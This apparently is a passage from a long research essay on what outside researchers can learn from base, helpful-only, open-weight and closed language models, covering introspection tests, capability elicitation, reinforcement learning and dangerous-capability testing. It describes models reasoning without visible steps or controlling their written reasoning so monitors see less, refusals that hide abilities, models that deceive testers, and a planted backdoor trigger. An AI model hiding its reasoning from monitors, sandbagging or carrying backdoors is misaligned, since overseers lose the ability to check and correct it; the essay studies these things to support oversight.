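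The study supports the modest claim that post-training does not teach refusal from scratch. It offers much weaker support for the claim that ordinary human text produces the mechanism found in chat models, because the evidence about internal patterns is clean only for the two models whose pretraining data is suspect. A fully open model such as Olmo 3 would provide better evidence. Counting refusals requires only permission to sample text, but testing whether the pattern carries over requires white-box access to both the base and chat models, so only the company can run that test on a frontier model.

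### What company researchers found in their own checkpoints

Anthropic's staff can run tests on the base models behind Claude. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used some of them to study whether a model can report accurately on its own internal state. To represent a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations while asking it about the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to identify the concept and report an injection before writing the word, so that it could not have worked out the answer from its own text.

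At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and it made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The base models often reported injections that had not happened. After Lindsey subtracted these false reports, no base model scored above zero. Lindsey concluded that post-training is key to bringing out the ability.

The study also included helpful-only versions of the Claude models, each made from the same base model as the public version. Any difference between the two versions must therefore come from post-training, which makes this a cleaner comparison than one between different products. Some older public models were reluctant to take part in the exercise, and their helpful-only versions did better, but other helpful-only versions made many false reports. Lindsey is more cautious about differences between Claude models, which could come from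 pretraining, post-training or both.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on Claude's base models, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats it on open-weight ones. Some of its contributors work at Anthropic, but the models and code are public, so a university group with enough hardware could check the results. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 42 per cent of trials without one and about 40 per cent of trials with one, so it could not tell them apart. A text predictor might well output yes about that often, since the prompt gives the chance of an injection as 50 per cent.

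Prompt format does not explain the base model's failure. The base model received the dialogue as plain text, but Gemma's assistant still made no false reports when the researchers removed its chat template. The assistant did start falsely reporting injections when they rewrote the dialogue as a story or gave the speakers ordinary names. A researcher who had tested it only in those formats might have concluded that it lacked the ability too.

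The researchers could also find out when the ability appears, because Ai2 publishes Olmo 3.1 32B at four stages of training. They scored each checkpoint by subtracting the rate of false reports from the rate of correct ones. The score was −11.5 percentage points after training on example answers and +9.8 after preference training, by which point false reports had fallen almost to zero.

That comparison shows when the change happened but not what caused it, since the preference stage used new data as well as a new method. To separate the two, the researchers trained the earlier checkpoint themselves on 5,000 pairs of replies, each with a preferred and a rejected one. Standard preference training raised the score to +14.4. Training on the preferred replies alone left it at −13.5, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies lowered it to −21.8. No single subject area in the data was necessary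 for the increase. The contrast between better and worse replies therefore seems to produce the ability. To do this with a frontier model, an outside researcher would need permission to fine-tune its intermediate checkpoints, which is much more access than prompting the base model requires.

Post-training also hid much of the ability it had produced. When the researchers weakened the representation of refusal in Gemma's assistant, correct reports rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent of trials, while false ones rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant would have combined these two effects and made the ability look much weaker than it was.

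### Tracing the visibility of reasoning

Companies monitor an assistant's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring is harder if a model can solve problems without writing its reasoning down, or can control what the written reasoning shows. OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* to examine how different parts of development affect these two abilities.

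Wang and colleagues traced the ability to reason without visible steps largely to pretraining. It improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; a model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Some changes to the model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

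OpenAI's earlier studies were more reassuring about reinforcement learning. In December 2025, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that a model's control over its visible reasoning fell quickly with more post-training, and that in Olmo 3 it fell more than tenfold over the course of reinforcement learning. These results need not contradict the November study, which reports only that reinforcement learning can increase control. The models and training recipes differ, and finding out which difference reverses the effect would require an experiment that varied them one at a time.

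Outsiders can repeat the Olmo 3 measurement and look for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning in open-weight model families. But they cannot repeat the tests on OpenAI's models, which have the new architectures and the largest training runs.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models and proposed that developers use it to compare progress. Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator, calculated from the figures for 13 models that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. They needed no access to the models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026)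 wants every leading company to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of task its assistants can do without written reasoning.

Published measurements like these may be nearly as good as access for studying trends, and they burden the company much less. But the company chooses the test. OpenAI measured perplexity on text from its own codebase, so outsiders cannot test an open-weight model on the same scale or find out whether prose would show the same acceleration. They also cannot use the figures to study questions that nobody at OpenAI considered.

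### What a closed model can support

Most researchers who want to study a frontier model have to use the commercial product. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that this undermines most of the conclusions researchers want to draw. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it in a hidden way and returns text, and they identify three problems with studying one.

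A model's name does not fully specify what a researcher tested. On a test of whether numbers are prime, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 per cent, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available. When a company retires a model, nobody can replicate the research on it. Companies also rarely disclose the hardware and numerical precision they use, both of which can affect output.

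It is hard to assign credit for a chatbot's behavior because the product contains more than a language model. Hidden instructions, filters, web search and the rule for choosing tokens may all affect the reply. If a chatbot does well at arithmetic, the language model may be good at it, or the product may be passing the problems to a calculator. Comparing the base model with the product would attribute all those effects to post-training.

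Text output leaves out most of what the model computed, which is called the information restriction problem. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with either leaves or water. To test whether a model's predictions fit the physical world, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water". The model's most probable word may be neither of these, so its text may never show which of the two it rates higher. Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different test that probably favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Researchers also can't rely on a model to state its own probabilities. In Jang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o described a distribution correctly and then failed to sample from it.

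The second and third columns below show Michaelov and colleagues' verdict for each research aim. The last column applies their reasoning to a base model that a company hosts in a fixed version, with log-probabilities and without filters or hidden instructions.

| Research aim | Closed model | Open-weight model | Hosted base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a system can do something | Yes | Yes | Yes |
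| Producing solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring what a model does | Only in principle, with stable versions | Yes | Yes, for as long as the company keeps that version |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if researchers can also separate the model from the product | Yes | Yes, if the other model is available on the same terms |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, with fuller output information as well | Yes | Mostly, if researchers can get the probability of any token they choose |
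| Explaining behaviour from internals | No | Sometimes, since some questions also need training data or code | No, unless the company opens the internals too |

Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that use closed models without dealing with these problems. They allow exceptions, such as research on how chatbots affect the public, which should study the products that people use. They answer the objection that only closed models reach the highest performance by saying that nobody should choose a closed model because of its reported scores, since the comparisons behind those scores are unreliable. That is good advice for a linguist who just needs a language model for an experiment, but it is less useful to someone studying the frontier models themselves, unless open-weight models can stand in for them.

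Hosting a base model would do the most to solve the credit assignment problem. Michaelov and colleagues cite the original GPT-3, which OpenAI hosted without a surrounding product, as proof that a company can do this. A company worried about misuse might still put a filter in front of the model. Researchers could work around a filter that returned an error whenever it blocked something, because they could count the errors. But if the filter silently rewrote the text, they again couldn't tell what came from the base model.

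Companies can retire the models they host. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which had given researchers access to a base model and to the probabilities of tokens they chose. Michaelov and colleagues ask companies to let users specify an exact version and to promise to keep it available for a reasonable period. They know of no provider that does both. A promise of continued access would matter more for a base model than for most products, because researchers may want to compare it with assistants that the company has not yet made.

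For the before-and-after comparison, researchers need hosted access to both the base model and the assistant trained from it, without the assistant's filters and hidden instructions. They also need to be able to give both models the same plain text. The company would have to confirm that the assistant was trained from that base model, list the stages of training in between, and say when assistant-like text entered the data. This would be enough to repeat the refusal counts on a frontier model without the company handing over weights. Testing whether the internal pattern carries over would also require remote access to both models' activations.

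## Finding out what a model can do

Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it can show where a behaviour came from. But someone deciding whether a model is safe to release usually wants to know how much harm a person could do with it. To find out, testers have to measure abilities that the model may not show when asked, and the result depends on which version they test.

### Abilities that a test can miss

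A capability is something a model can do under favourable conditions. A propensity is how likely the model is to do that thing under given conditions when nobody is trying to bring it out. For example, a locksmith has the capability to open your front door but very little propensity to do it. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the full extent of an ability. Testers do this by rewriting the prompt, adding worked examples to it, letting the model try hundreds of times, giving it tools or fine-tuning it.

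Success at a task proves that the model can do it, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that the tester prompted it badly.

Bowen and colleagues show that refusals can hide much of what a model knows. They gave four assistants about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 answered 70 to 75 per cent correctly. The researchers then had another model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe, and o1 complied with only 10 to 15 per cent of those. A tester who had only the open requests would have seen o1 fail nearly all of them, even though it could answer most of the multiple-choice questions on the same chemistry.

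A weak prompt can hide just as much of a model's ability. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked Llama base models to judge whether answers were correct. Even with a prompt that Anthropic had carefully tuned for base models, accuracy was often no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on correct labels, the same models correctly judged 78 per cent of mathematics solutions and 92 per cent of answers to TruthfulQA. But the 2,560 labelled examples might have taught the models something new, and to rule that out, a researcher has to draw out the ability without supplying any answers.

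### Elicitation without an answer key

Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, devised a way to do this, which they call internal coherence maximization. They start with a pile of claims, such as worked solutions to sums, and no labels. An algorithm then searches for the set of True and False labels that the base model finds most predictable as a whole. It scores a labelled set $D$ like this:

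$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\bigr) - I(D)$$

The sum adds up the log-probability of the label $y_i$ on each claim $x_i$, given all the other labelled claims. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both labelled True. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The method relies on the base model's tendency to continue the pattern in a document. If the labels so far mark correct sums True and wrong ones False, the model may give the right label for the next sum a probability of 0.9. If the labels are jumbled, the probability is 0.5, no better than chance. Four labels at 0.9 add −0.42 to the total log probability (before weighting), and four at 0.5 add −2.77, so the search favours the consistent pattern. Labelling everything True would also be very predictable, so the score includes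 a penalty for contradictions.

The search starts with about eight randomly labeled claims. At each step, the algorithm picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, fixes any contradictions, and compares the new score with the old one. It keeps every change that raises the score and some that lower it, though it keeps the latter less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the final labels.

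| Task | The model's own labels | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Choosing the better of two assistant replies | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The figures are percentages correct after fine-tuning. People scored only 60 per cent on the blog posts, so on that task the researchers drew out an ability that their own annotators lacked. They also tried labels with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors. These gave worse results, which suggests that the method finds a distinction the model already makes.

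The method fails when the model has no such distinction. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems and always counted the one that mentioned the sun as "better". The model had no way to find out about this preference, and the method did no better than chance.

The researchers also used a version of the method on the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet, which outsiders cannot use. The model labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, used it to train an assistant, and compared the result with an assistant trained the same way from production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

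*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer a pretrained model to a finished assistant. Methods of this kind need a starting point that resembles the process that produced the data, and a pretrained model is the closest practical approximation. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned pretrained model beat commercial chat models on their main tasks, but they only prompted the chat models, so the comparison does not show which kind of model is better to fine-tune.

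The method is useful in testing for dangerous capabilities because it needs no answer key, which specialists may be unable or unwilling to write. It does require log-probabilities and permission to fine-tune. It also measures only recognition, so a model that can pick the correct laboratory procedure from a pair may still be unable to write one itself.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

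Much recent post-training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code with tests, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds abilities or only makes existing ones easier to draw out. If it only makes rare successes more common, testing the base model with enough attempts would show the limit of what this training can produce from it. If it adds abilities, a base model that looks harmless could still be trained into a dangerous one.

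The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Researchers make $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ successes and compute:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts, and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 126 of them exclude the success, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. Large values of $k$ reveal rare abilities. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

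Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as $k$ grew. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's results over the course of training, on competition problems held back from the training set.

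| Version | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In an easier set, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt was sound throughout. By contrast, a distilled model, trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did better than its base model even when both had many attempts at each problem.

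Only the mathematics results concern base models in the strict sense, because the code and image tests started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. Yue and colleagues also left worked examples out of the prompts, so they may have understated what the base models could do.

Later work has added evidence for their side. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small Qwen model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training mostly taught it to lay out its answers properly, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. In November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* reported that this kind of training changes a model's outputs without changing its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

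Some researchers criticize pass@k itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter version that also requires correct reasoning, and argues that training promotes such reasoning. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. In typical training, a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. But it can narrow the model's output and make other problems harder to solve.

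Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but more problems that had been solvable stopped being solved. Luck can explain a few of the new successes, because a model can fail 256 times on a problem it occasionally solves. In another experiment, they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which pushes the model away from wrong answers it has tried. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests, a result that is harder to attribute to luck. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on AIME 2025 but by less than half a point on the other three tests.

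The clearest counterexample is *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned a puzzle game from 2010 into a new programming language, so that no solutions could have been in the pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved nothing in 128 attempts. Ordinary training failed because the model never produced a correct solution to reward. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. The starting model was instruction-tuned, so strictly the result shows that training took an assistant, not a base model, beyond what it could do before.

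In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed that doubt by pretraining a small model themselves on a made-up system of rules for rewriting strings of letters. The model learned single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning it began to combine them, turning "bae" straight into "a". Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, but afterwards it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

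The hardest string problems were hard because the pretrained model could do the individual steps but could not write them all out within a limit of 256 tokens. Whether a learned shortcut counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. The distinction hardly matters to someone assessing danger, because the trained model can finish tasks within the token limit that it could not finish before.

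Two other positive results are weaker. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But they also trained the models on a few solutions written by a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model expands the range of problems a model can solve. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that require two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each question, it solved 81 of 100, against 77 before training. It gained five questions and lost one. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about a fifth of the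 time. Their "base" was also an instruction-tuned model.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. That fits most of these results. Training on familiar mathematics mainly makes known solutions more frequent, and new abilities appear when the trainer finds a way to reward partial progress on problems just out of reach. A base model's score at large $k$ is a reasonable guide to what short, ordinary training will bring out, but a determined developer, or a thief with the weights, could train the model beyond it. All of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and companies train much larger ones for much longer.

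Pass@k can also overstate practical danger. An attacker trying to break into a computer can run 256 attempts and see which one works, but someone with 256 recipes for a poison, one of them correct, has no safe way to find out which. Pass@1 is a better measure of the danger in the poison case.

### The case for a helpful-only model

Base models are hard to test for danger. Yue and colleagues found that, without examples to follow, they often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Evaluators can make up for this on a short problem by letting the model try hundreds of times, but less easily on a long task in which it acts as an agent. An agent has to call its tools in a fixed format, wait for the results and carry on, perhaps for dozens of steps. A base model may write the tool's reply itself, because that is how the document would continue. If a model gets the format right in 95 per cent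 of its steps, it will complete 20 steps without an error only 36 per cent of the time. A low score on such a task may reflect poor formatting more than lack of skill, so an evaluator who treated it as a measure of skill would understate the danger.

A helpful-only model follows instructions, so it avoids most of this trouble. Bowen and colleagues say such a model should not refuse and, on harmless subjects, should be at least as capable as the finished assistant. Testers can use the second standard as a check. If a helpful-only model does worse than the assistant at ordinary chemistry, its score on dangerous chemistry is probably too low as well.

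They argue that companies should test both this "pre-mitigation" version and the "post-mitigation" assistant that customers use, because the right response depends on both sets of results.

| | Assistant reliably refuses | Assistant often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Release is probably safe, even with open weights | Release may be safe, but the company should improve refusals before its next model |
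| **Dangerous ability found** | Offer the model only through a restricted API and protect the weights | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues' chemistry test shows how the grid works and how much its results depend on where the limit is set. GPT-4o scored about as well as o1 on the multiple-choice questions but complied with half of the dangerous requests. If the limit is 60 per cent accuracy, OpenAI should have held GPT-4o back until it had better safeguards, but could have offered o1 through an API. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 55 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 45 per cent, might have been safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80 per cent, all four models were fit to release. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration and do not claim to know the right limit.

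The researchers had no access to the pre-mitigation versions, so they used the assistants' multiple-choice scores instead. They checked this substitute on open-weight Llama 3 models, where helpful-only fine-tuning greatly reduced refusals but left the multiple-choice scores about the same. But choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through a synthesis, and testing that ability requires a model that won't refuse to help.

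A survey of the companies in early 2025 found that few reported both kinds of result, though OpenAI did in its report on o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused, and Google's tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the finished model. Outside evaluators mostly worked with the public assistants. METR has since said, however, that OpenAI gave it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release, which appears to mean access without the usual safeguards.

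A company might reply that one good argument for safety is enough. If the model cannot do something dangerous, its refusals don't matter, and if it always refuses, nobody can use the ability. Bowen and colleagues answer that people find ways around refusals and that weights can leak, so a company should know what the model can do without its safeguards. Testing refusals on a harmless model also shows whether they will hold when a later model is dangerous. The point about leaks is convincing for any model with a dangerous ability. The point about later models is a reason to plan ahead, but it does not show that releasing the present model would be unsafe.

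Another objection is that a helpful-only model is a hazard, since it is one more copy for someone to steal. Bowen and colleagues think restricted access and good security can deal with this. They also accept that their proposal mainly addresses misuse and offers limited insight into a model that deceives its testers.

### When a negative result means something

Even a helpful-only model can fail a test on a task it could learn, because its developer trained it to be a general assistant, perhaps with no practice at that task. An evaluator who tested the model on Sun and colleagues' puzzles only before the extra training would have reported that it could not solve them. Someone who steals the weights can do such training too, so a failed test is weak evidence of what a thief could do with the model until the evaluator has made a serious attempt to fine-tune it on the task.

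With enough fine-tuning, an evaluator is teaching the model an ability rather than finding one. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained on 742 puzzles. An evaluator can limit the problem by using few examples, testing on different tasks from those in training, and reporting how much data and computing the result took. A dangerous ability that appears after 50 examples is more worrying than one that takes a month of training. Wen and colleagues' method reduces the problem further because the labels come from the model itself and cannot bring in outside knowledge. This method is one of the better reasons for an evaluator to want the base model as well.

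The evaluator should also match the effort to the threat. If the concern is members of the public using a website, the evaluator should test what they could get by clever prompting. The assistant's propensities matter in that case, and the base model is a poor guide to them because, as with refusals, its behaviour changes with the document it is continuing.

A helpful-only model that testers are allowed to fine-tune is better than a base model for answering most questions about danger. The base model is better for finding out what the model learned in pretraining and what later training might bring out.

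| Question | Model to test | What testers need to do |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the product help with a dangerous request? | The deployed assistant, with its filters | Send prompts, including attempts to get round refusals |
| What could a user do if the safeguards failed? | The helpful-only model | Prompt it many times and give it tools |
| What could someone with stolen weights do? | The helpful-only model, and the base model if that could leak too | Fine-tune on the dangerous task |
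| What can the model recognise that prompting does not bring out? | The base model | Read log-probabilities and fine-tune |
| Did reinforcement learning add an ability? | The checkpoints from just before and just after it | Sample both hundreds of times per problem |

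## Whether open-weight or smaller models can stand in

Most of the experiments described so far used models that anyone can download, and researchers learned a good deal from them. One objection to the campaign for access is therefore that a closed base model would add little, since researchers can already sample, alter and inspect open-weight base models without asking permission. The objection holds if open models are close enough in ability to closed ones, and if findings from one model also apply to another.

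### The gap between open and closed base models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is one of the strongest base models that anyone can download. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, offers it as a separate download from the assistant. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Olmo 3 Base was trained on less than a fifth as much text.

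Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can measure how far open base models trail the ones beneath Claude and GPT. Even developers of open models can compare their base models only with each other's. *Kimi K2 Base*, the page for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives scores only for open pretrained models. One of these is an older Qwen model, included because Alibaba had not yet released the base checkpoint of the newer one.

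The published estimates of the gap therefore compare finished assistants. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach the same score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag is longer for some abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for hacking and other security tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training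 data, which would make some open models look better than they are.

For base models the lag is probably longer than three or four months. DeepSeek estimated that V4's assistant was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning at its release, which NVIDIA (2026) dates to 23 April. That was more than seven months ago, so a researcher who uses V4-Pro-Base today is working with roughly the frontier of a year ago. Stronger open-weight assistants have appeared since, but their base models were not always released.

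A comparison of assistants may also fail to show a difference between their base models, because a developer can make up for weaker pretraining with better post-training. And pretraining may now improve more in a year than it used to, if the acceleration that METR found at OpenAI is typical.

### What researchers lacked in 2023

The best evidence that closed models held research back comes from 2023, when the gap between open and closed models was much wider. That April, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety. They started with work published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller safety organisations, then added relevant papers that cited it. For each paper, they recorded how the researchers had accessed the model they studied.

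Researchers at companies and other private labs used a model built by their own organisation in 26 of 37 papers. Academics did so in one of 18 papers, and used open models in ten, an API in five and a mixture in two. Model access also varied by research subject. Five of the 15 papers on evaluating models relied on an API alone, but none of the 25 interpretability papers or the 19 alignment papers did. Most of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning.

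These counts probably overstate how much of the field's work took place inside companies, because the search began with the companies' publications. They also leave out projects that nobody carried out, for which Bucknall and Trager relied on their 12 interviews. One academic described projects that their lab had passed over to avoid the limits on access. Another needed to fine-tune a large model and found that even the open ones were too expensive and complicated to train.

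Seven of the twelve brought up emergent abilities, which large models have and smaller ones lack. One cited variable binding, in which a user tells the model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then uses only the letters. GPT-4 had no trouble with this, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled. The researcher wondered whether it was worth looking for the mechanism behind an ability in a model that did not have it.

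By contrast, lack of access hardly limited interpretability researchers at the time, because their methods were too immature for the largest models. Many worked on toy models with a single layer.

Open releases have since resolved the variable-binding complaint, because researchers can now download models far stronger than the original GPT-4, which they could not study in 2023. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. But GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158, so researchers who want to study abilities that only the very best models have still face much the same problem.

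The complaint about cost still partly holds. At about one byte per parameter, the weights of V4-Pro-Base take up 1.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and fine-tuning needs several times more memory. DeepSeek also released a smaller base model, V4-Flash-Base, whose weights would fit on four such chips, so a well-funded university group could run it. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beats the company's previous base model on most benchmarks.

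Eight of the interviewees complained that they knew too little about how the models had been made, and open weights have done little to fix this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Olmo 3 and a Swiss model that Mozilla praises do come with one, but neither is among the strongest open models. A researcher usually has to choose between a very capable open base model and a well-documented one.

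### What carries over from one model to another

An open model that perfectly matched a frontier model in ability would still not be a good substitute for every purpose. Michaelov and colleagues found that open weights are enough for most kinds of scientific claim, but this finding covers only claims about the model the researcher tested.

Methods developed on open-weight models are more likely to carry over to frontier models than other kinds of results. Wen and colleagues' method for drawing out abilities without an answer key worked on both Llama models and the base model behind Claude 4 Sonnet. An outsider could develop such a method on open models alone, then ask a company to run the finished experiment on its own model. That is a much smaller request than general access, and probably the best practical use of the substitution argument.

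Findings about general mechanisms carry over less reliably between models. The base models behind Claude and the base version of Gemma 3 both failed to tell when researchers had injected a thought, which suggests that the failure is common to base models. But an internal pattern that controlled refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma did not do so in LLaMA 1. A researcher who had studied only Qwen would have drawn too broad a conclusion. Testing several unrelated model families makes such mistakes less likely, but a closed model could still be an exception.

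Facts about one company's model do not carry over to another's, as the opposite calibration results for GPT-4 and Qwen3 showed. Researchers also cannot use a stand-in to learn what is in a company's pretraining data, or which habits the company's assistant inherited from that data.

Effects of scale are harder to place, because researchers disagree about how sudden they are. As Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out, several studies have found that abilities improve smoothly as models grow. An apparent jump can come from the scoring. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and the model must get every token right. If $p$ is its accuracy on each token, and the errors are independent, its score is:

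$$p^{10}$$

When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent to 35 per cent. A researcher who saw only the scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly in the largest model, but could have anticipated it with log-probabilities from the two smaller models.

Being able to extrapolate from smaller models weakens the case for frontier access if the aim is to predict when an ability will arrive. It helps much less with finding out how a model does something, because a model that nearly always fails at a task has no complete mechanism to examine. Extrapolation also works only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

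A company might still tell researchers to wait, since an open model will reach the same level within months. That is reasonable advice for a linguist or a survey researcher, but it doesn't help someone who wants to find a problem before the company releases the model to customers.

### Small "analog" models

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, want the law to require a closer substitute. Any company that releases a frontier model would also have to release a small "analog" of it, with the same or a very similar architecture, the same training data and the same objectives. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters as the original, or 8 to 80 billion for a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

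The company would have to publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence one to three months after the frontier model came out. It would also publish a general description of the training data and either the training scripts or equivalent documentation. The delay would give the company time to find and deal with dangerous behaviour. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest a voluntary first year, after which regulators could fine non-compliant companies or suspend their releases.

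The proposal works only if safety research on the analog also applies to the original. The main evidence comes from experiments with steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One of the proposal's co-authors, Narmeen Oozeer, led an experiment on models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. The researchers found a vector that suppressed the backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then trained a small network to translate it for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. The trigger had worked almost every time in the larger models. With the translated vector, it worked less than 5 per cent of the time, within two percentage points of the rate for vectors made directly for those models.

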